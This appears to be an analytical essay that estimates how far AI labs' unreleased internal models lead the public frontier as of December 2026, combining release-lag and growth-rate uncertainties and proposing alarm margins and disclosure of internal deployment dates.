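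Outsiders may know about a model long before they can use it. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff got the first version, but the public waited three and a half months for a model of the same class. Redwood's figure is for someone who talks to lab researchers all the time and hears the rumours, so most people are further behind.

A direct calculation for one lab gives a similar answer. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used METR's graph of Anthropic's models to compare the best internal score with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The difference averaged about 5 points on the AECI, Anthropic's private version of the index. Variants of the calculation gave 4.5 to 5.4 points, and the highest figure allowed for the weeks when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. At the recent AECI rate of 29 points a year,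 5 points are about two months of progress.

This is the closest thing to a measurement of the hidden gap, but it covers only Anthropic. OpenAI had the best public model for part of the period, which makes the industry-wide gap smaller than Anthropic's. OpenAI or Google may have had the best internal model, which would make the industry-wide gap larger. The period starts with Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model that Anthropic held for an unusually long time, so the average gap may be larger than in a typical seven months.

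Competitive pressure may also be weaker than when Redwood wrote. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the company said it had delayed training its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives Anthropic little reason to expect investors to punish a delay. Redwood expected the pressure to ease if one company's AI sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead.

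### The case for a large and growing gap

Patel thinks the leading labs may stop releasing anything close to their best models because the extra work of a release weakens their incentive. Besides safeguards and legal review, a release requires training the model in skills the lab's own researchers don't need, such as making slide decks or animated videos.

Patel also expects releases to become politically risky. He thinks AI systems that can do some white-collar jobs from start to finish are a year or two away. If each new model then threatens another group of workers, a lab could avoid a public or government backlash by keeping its best models to itself. The benefits of release would also shrink, because a lab that expects to reach superintelligence first stands to earn far more from that than from a few extra months of sales.

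This is a forecast, and most of it concerns a stage the labs have not reached. They still sell access to very strong models and compete hard for customers. But the part about safeguards has already come true at Anthropic, where misuse filters are delaying releases.

Regulation can also widen the gap, because a lab can keep using a model internally while it prepares the documents required for release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written four months after Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview, warns that many safety measures delay the public's access to a model but not the lab's. It recommends delaying public release only if the lab also slows development and internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report, including an assessment of catastrophic risks, before they release a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements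 from the start of 2027.

The strongest claim about the present comes from the two dozen insiders who told Mills that unreleased models were far more powerful than public ones. She reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and that people at both companies have debated ending public releases of frontier models. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

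Her sources, unlike outsiders, have seen the models. But they are describing something that worries them, and a few spectacular results in mathematics or cybersecurity can make a model look far more powerful. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro are three ECI points apart, and few users would have called that difference enormous. If the sources meant a broad advantage, their description fits a gap of 6 or more points better than a gap of 3.

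### What the autumn's models imply

Two internal models from September 2026 help narrow the range. OpenAI's next-generation model, which the company called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. Three months later, on 5 December, the best public models were Claude Fable 5.2, from 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from 17 November. If they are as good as OpenAI's September model, the public is at least three months behind. If they are worse, the public is more than three months behind, and if they are better, the gap could be less than three months.

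The comparison is difficult because OpenAI demonstrated the September model mainly on mathematics, with thousands of copies working at once. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a finished version of the September model. If so, OpenAI took at least 73 days to release it, and users outside the company have had it for less than three weeks.

The other model, labelled Model 4 on METR's graph, was available to most of Anthropic's employees by late September. dprkay assumes that it belongs to the Mythos class because of its high score and the timing. Anthropic's next public model of that class was Fable 5.2. If Model 4 was Fable 5.2, the release lag was about six weeks, and by 5 December the public was a little over two months behind Anthropic. Neither identification is certain, but both suggest a staleness of two to three months.

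A six-month lag fits these dates less well, although GPT-4's lag was that long. For the public to be six months behind, some lab must have had a model as good as Fable 5.2 by 5 June, before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic probably didn't, since its risk report covered events up to 15 July and the strongest model it described was only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. So OpenAI or Google would have needed a long, well-hidden lead.

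A one-month staleness is just as hard to believe, because Fable 5.2 had already been out for 26 days by 5 December, and Anthropic must have had it for at least a few weeks before that to test it. The low end is therefore about five or six weeks. Early snapshots, which are weaker than the finished model, could lower it slightly.

### Anthropic's release pause

Anthropic has since paused the release of its best models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause, which has no end date.

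This makes a hidden gap of zero very unlikely. A company doesn't need to postpone a launch unless it has a model to launch, and Amodei complained that the classifiers were not good enough for more capable models.

The pause has no known length to put into the formula, but we don't need one to estimate today's gap. That gap depends on how far the internal frontier has moved in the time since it was at the public level. The pause's end date matters only for forecasting, because staleness keeps growing until some lab releases a better model.

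The gap would grow as follows if no lab set a new public record, assuming 2.5 months of staleness on 5 December and progress of 16 points a year.

| Date | Staleness, months | Hidden gap, ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 January 2027 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 February 2027 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 1 March 2027 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 1 June 2027 | 8.3 | 11.1 |

A rival's release will probably interrupt this climb. Industry records have come every 48 days on average, which would put the next one around 27 December, though OpenAI's new safety requirements could delay it. Staleness will then fall to the age of the rival's model, but the gap will close only partly if Anthropic still has a stronger unreleased model. An average of past release lags would not reflect any of this, because it is based partly on Anthropic releasing its models within a few months.

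At the same time, Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use during testing, according to a CyberScoop article quoting Amodei. These restrictions don't shrink the hidden gap, but they should slow the research that the model contributes to.

The six-week training delay and a shift of staff both tend to narrow the gap, because they hold back the internal frontier. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and it is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These steps could slow internal progress in early 2027, but they can have had little effect by 5 December, five days after the announcement, and they don't constrain OpenAI or Google.

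### Combining the uncertainties

The gap is the lag times the growth rate, so errors in either one affect the estimate. If the lag is 3 months, uncertain by a factor of 3 (a 90% range of 1 to 9 months), and the rate is 1.17 ECI points a month, uncertain by a factor of 2, then the central estimate of the gap is 3 × 1.17, or about 3.5 points.

Multiplying the two factors would give 6, which is too pessimistic, because independent errors seldom reach their extremes together. If both quantities are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the squared logarithms of the factors add up:

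combined factor = e^√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) = e^√(1.21 + 0.48) = 3.7

The gap is therefore roughly 1 to 13 points (3.5/3.7 to 3.5 × 3.7). The lag contributes 1.21 of the total variance of 1.69, or about 70%.

The evidence for December 2026 supports narrower ranges for both release lag and growth rate, but the calculation also needs a range for how far individual models fall from the trend.

| Input | Central value | Factor | 90% range |
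|---|---|---|---|
| Staleness on 5 December | 2.5 months | 2 | 1.25 to 5 months |
| Internal trend rate | 16 points a year | 1.4 | 11 to 22 points a year |
| Best internal model's gain relative to the trend | 1 | 2 | 0.5 to 2 |

The staleness range is based on the September models and the dates of the latest releases. Its upper end allows for the possibility that OpenAI or Google has a lead that outsiders don't know about.

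The rate of 16 points a year lies between the two-year average of 14 and the 19 implied by METR's finding at Anthropic. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently, which would favour the upper half of the range. The lower half covers the possibility that METR measured a temporary burst.

The scatter range comes from the tests on known cases. With the lag fixed at three months, the formula missed by more than two points on about one day in three, and Mythos Preview was up to twice as far ahead as predicted. Because that test held the lag constant, its errors don't include the uncertainty about staleness.

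The central gap is 2.5 × 16/12, or 3.3 points. The three factors combine to 2.8, which gives a range of 1.2 to 9.4 points. Staleness and scatter each account for about 45% of the variance, and the rate for only about a tenth. The rate of AI progress, though long disputed, therefore matters much less to this estimate than two facts the labs could disclose.

For time horizon and effective compute, which grow exponentially, the factor of 2.8 applies to the logarithm. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a staleness of 2.5 months is 0.69 doublings, with a range of 0.25 to 1.96. Raising 2 to the number of doublings converts it to a ratio.

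| Scale | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at the current rate | 2.5 months | 0.9 to 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 3.3 points | 1.2 to 9.4 points |
| Time horizon | × 1.6 | × 1.2 to × 3.9 |
| Effective compute | × 1.7 | × 1.2 to × 4.4 |

If the best public model could finish 20-hour tasks half the time, the best internal model could probably do the same with tasks of about 32 hours, though that figure could plausibly range from 24 to 78 hours. The figures for effective compute look more certain than they are, because they use the same uncertainty as the other scales even though the estimate of their growth rate is older and less certain.

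The input ranges are judgements rather than statistical fits, so the 90% figure is approximate. There is about a 60% chance that the gap is worth less than three months of progress, about a one-in-three chance that it is worth three to six months, and about an 8% chance that it is worth more than six. Redwood's view is nearer the centre of the estimates, but the insiders who spoke to Mills could be right without anything unusual having happened.

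### When the errors are not independent

If labs wait longest to release their strongest models, as they did with GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, multiplying the average lag by the average gain underestimates the gap.

Multiplying the average lag by the average gain underestimates the gap if labs hold stronger models longer. For example, a hypothetical lab holds an ordinary model for one month and a strong one for six. The ordinary model gains as much as the trend predicts, and the strong one gains 1.5 times as much. The average lag is 3.5 months and the average gain is 1.25 times the trend, so multiplying them gives a gap worth 4.4 months of progress. But the ordinary model was one month ahead and the strong one was nine, so the average gap was five months.

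If the logarithms of staleness and scatter had a correlation of 0.5, the median gap for December 2026 would stay at 3.3 points and the average would rise from 4.1 points to 4.4. The upper end of the range would rise much more, from 9.4 points to nearly 12, because long delays and large leaps would tend to occur together.

The average exceeds the median even without correlation, because the gap can be 6 points larger than expected but not 6 points smaller. The median is the better figure for a typical day, but estimates of the total harm from hidden capabilities need the average, or a higher figure if harm grows faster than the gap.

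Long lags could also go with slow progress instead of fast. A worrying test result might lead a lab both to hold a model back and to slow its research, as Anthropic has begun to do. The errors in the lag and the growth rate would then partly cancel, but this would narrow the range only a little because the rate contributes so little of the uncertainty. Other labs would also have to slow down, since whichever lab is ahead sets the internal frontier.

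### Setting an alarm below the danger level

If an alarm based on public models used the central estimate of 3.3 points as its margin, it would come too late half the time, because an internal model would already have passed the danger level. To be 90% sure that no internal model has passed the danger level, the margin must cover 90% of the possible gaps:

margin = median gap × e^(z × s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the gap's logarithm, which is 0.63 for the range above, and z is the number of standard deviations for the chosen confidence level. For 90% confidence, z is 1.28 and the margin is 7.5 points.

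A wider margin causes more premature alarms. In the last column of the table, an alarm counts as false if it sounds more than three months before any internal model reaches the danger level.

| Chance that the alarm comes in time | Margin, ECI points | Typical lead time, months | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 5.7 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 3.1 | 53% |
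| 95% | 9.4 | 4.5 | 78% |

Going from 80% to 90% confidence nearly quadruples the rate of false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only starts a round of closer testing, a government can tolerate most alarms being early. If it halts releases or training, it would do a lot of harm for about half of all alarms to come months too soon, and officials might well start ignoring them.

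A margin of 4.4 times in effective compute would cover the gap between public and internal models with 95% confidence. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, had a buffer of about six times, which would be large enough to cover this gap. But Anthropic intended that buffer to cover the time between its own tests, and an outsider would need one that covers both that time and the hidden gap.

The table assumes that officials can act at once. Each month they need for testing and deciding adds 1.3 points to the margin, and reviews can take much longer than a month. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. That was 113 days later, even though METR had far more access than an ordinary outsider. A delay of that length would add 5 points.

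Public scores also rise in jumps. A single release can take the record from well below the alarm level to well above it, using up part of the margin before anyone has tested the new model. With a new record every 48 days and growth of 16 points a year, the average jump is about 2 points, so adding a point or two to the margin is a sensible precaution.

A release pause causes a worse problem, because the internal frontier could pass the danger level without triggering an alarm based on public scores if the best public score stayed the same for months. The alarm level should therefore fall by 1.3 points for every month without a new public record. If the public frontier hadn't moved since November, a 90% margin of 7.5 points would have grown to about 11 by 1 March 2027.

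### Which disclosure would help most

The trend rate accounts for only a tenth of the variance, so measuring it better would hardly narrow the range for the gap. Even if outsiders knew the internal rate exactly, the range would still be 1.3 to 8.9 points.

Knowing the staleness exactly would narrow the range to 1.5 to 7.2 points. That would require each leading lab to publish the date its staff first used each frontier model, including unreleased ones. Labs would also need to say which version each date refers to, because an early snapshot can be months of normal progress behind the finished model, as it was with Mythos Preview.

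A score for the best internal model would narrow the range a little more, because the formula would no longer be needed and the remaining error would come from the index itself. If the 90% interval for each model is about 1.8 points either way, the difference between two models is uncertain by about 2.5 points, so a measured gap of 3.3 points could be from 0.8 to 5.8. Testing both models on the same benchmarks would probably reduce this uncertainty further.

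It is still better to ask labs for dates first, because dates are almost as informative as scores and much easier to give. A lab can share dates without revealing anything about how it built its model, but rivals could learn from scores which methods are working. That kind of worry was behind Anthropic's redactions in METR's report.

Outsiders would also have a way to check the dates. According to CyberScoop, staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models, so they could confirm when a model came into use. Amodei's proposed legislation, as Lifland quotes it, would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins internal deployment of a new frontier model. If a rule made the date of each assessment public within a few days, outsiders would know when internal deployment began, even if the assessment itself stayed confidential.
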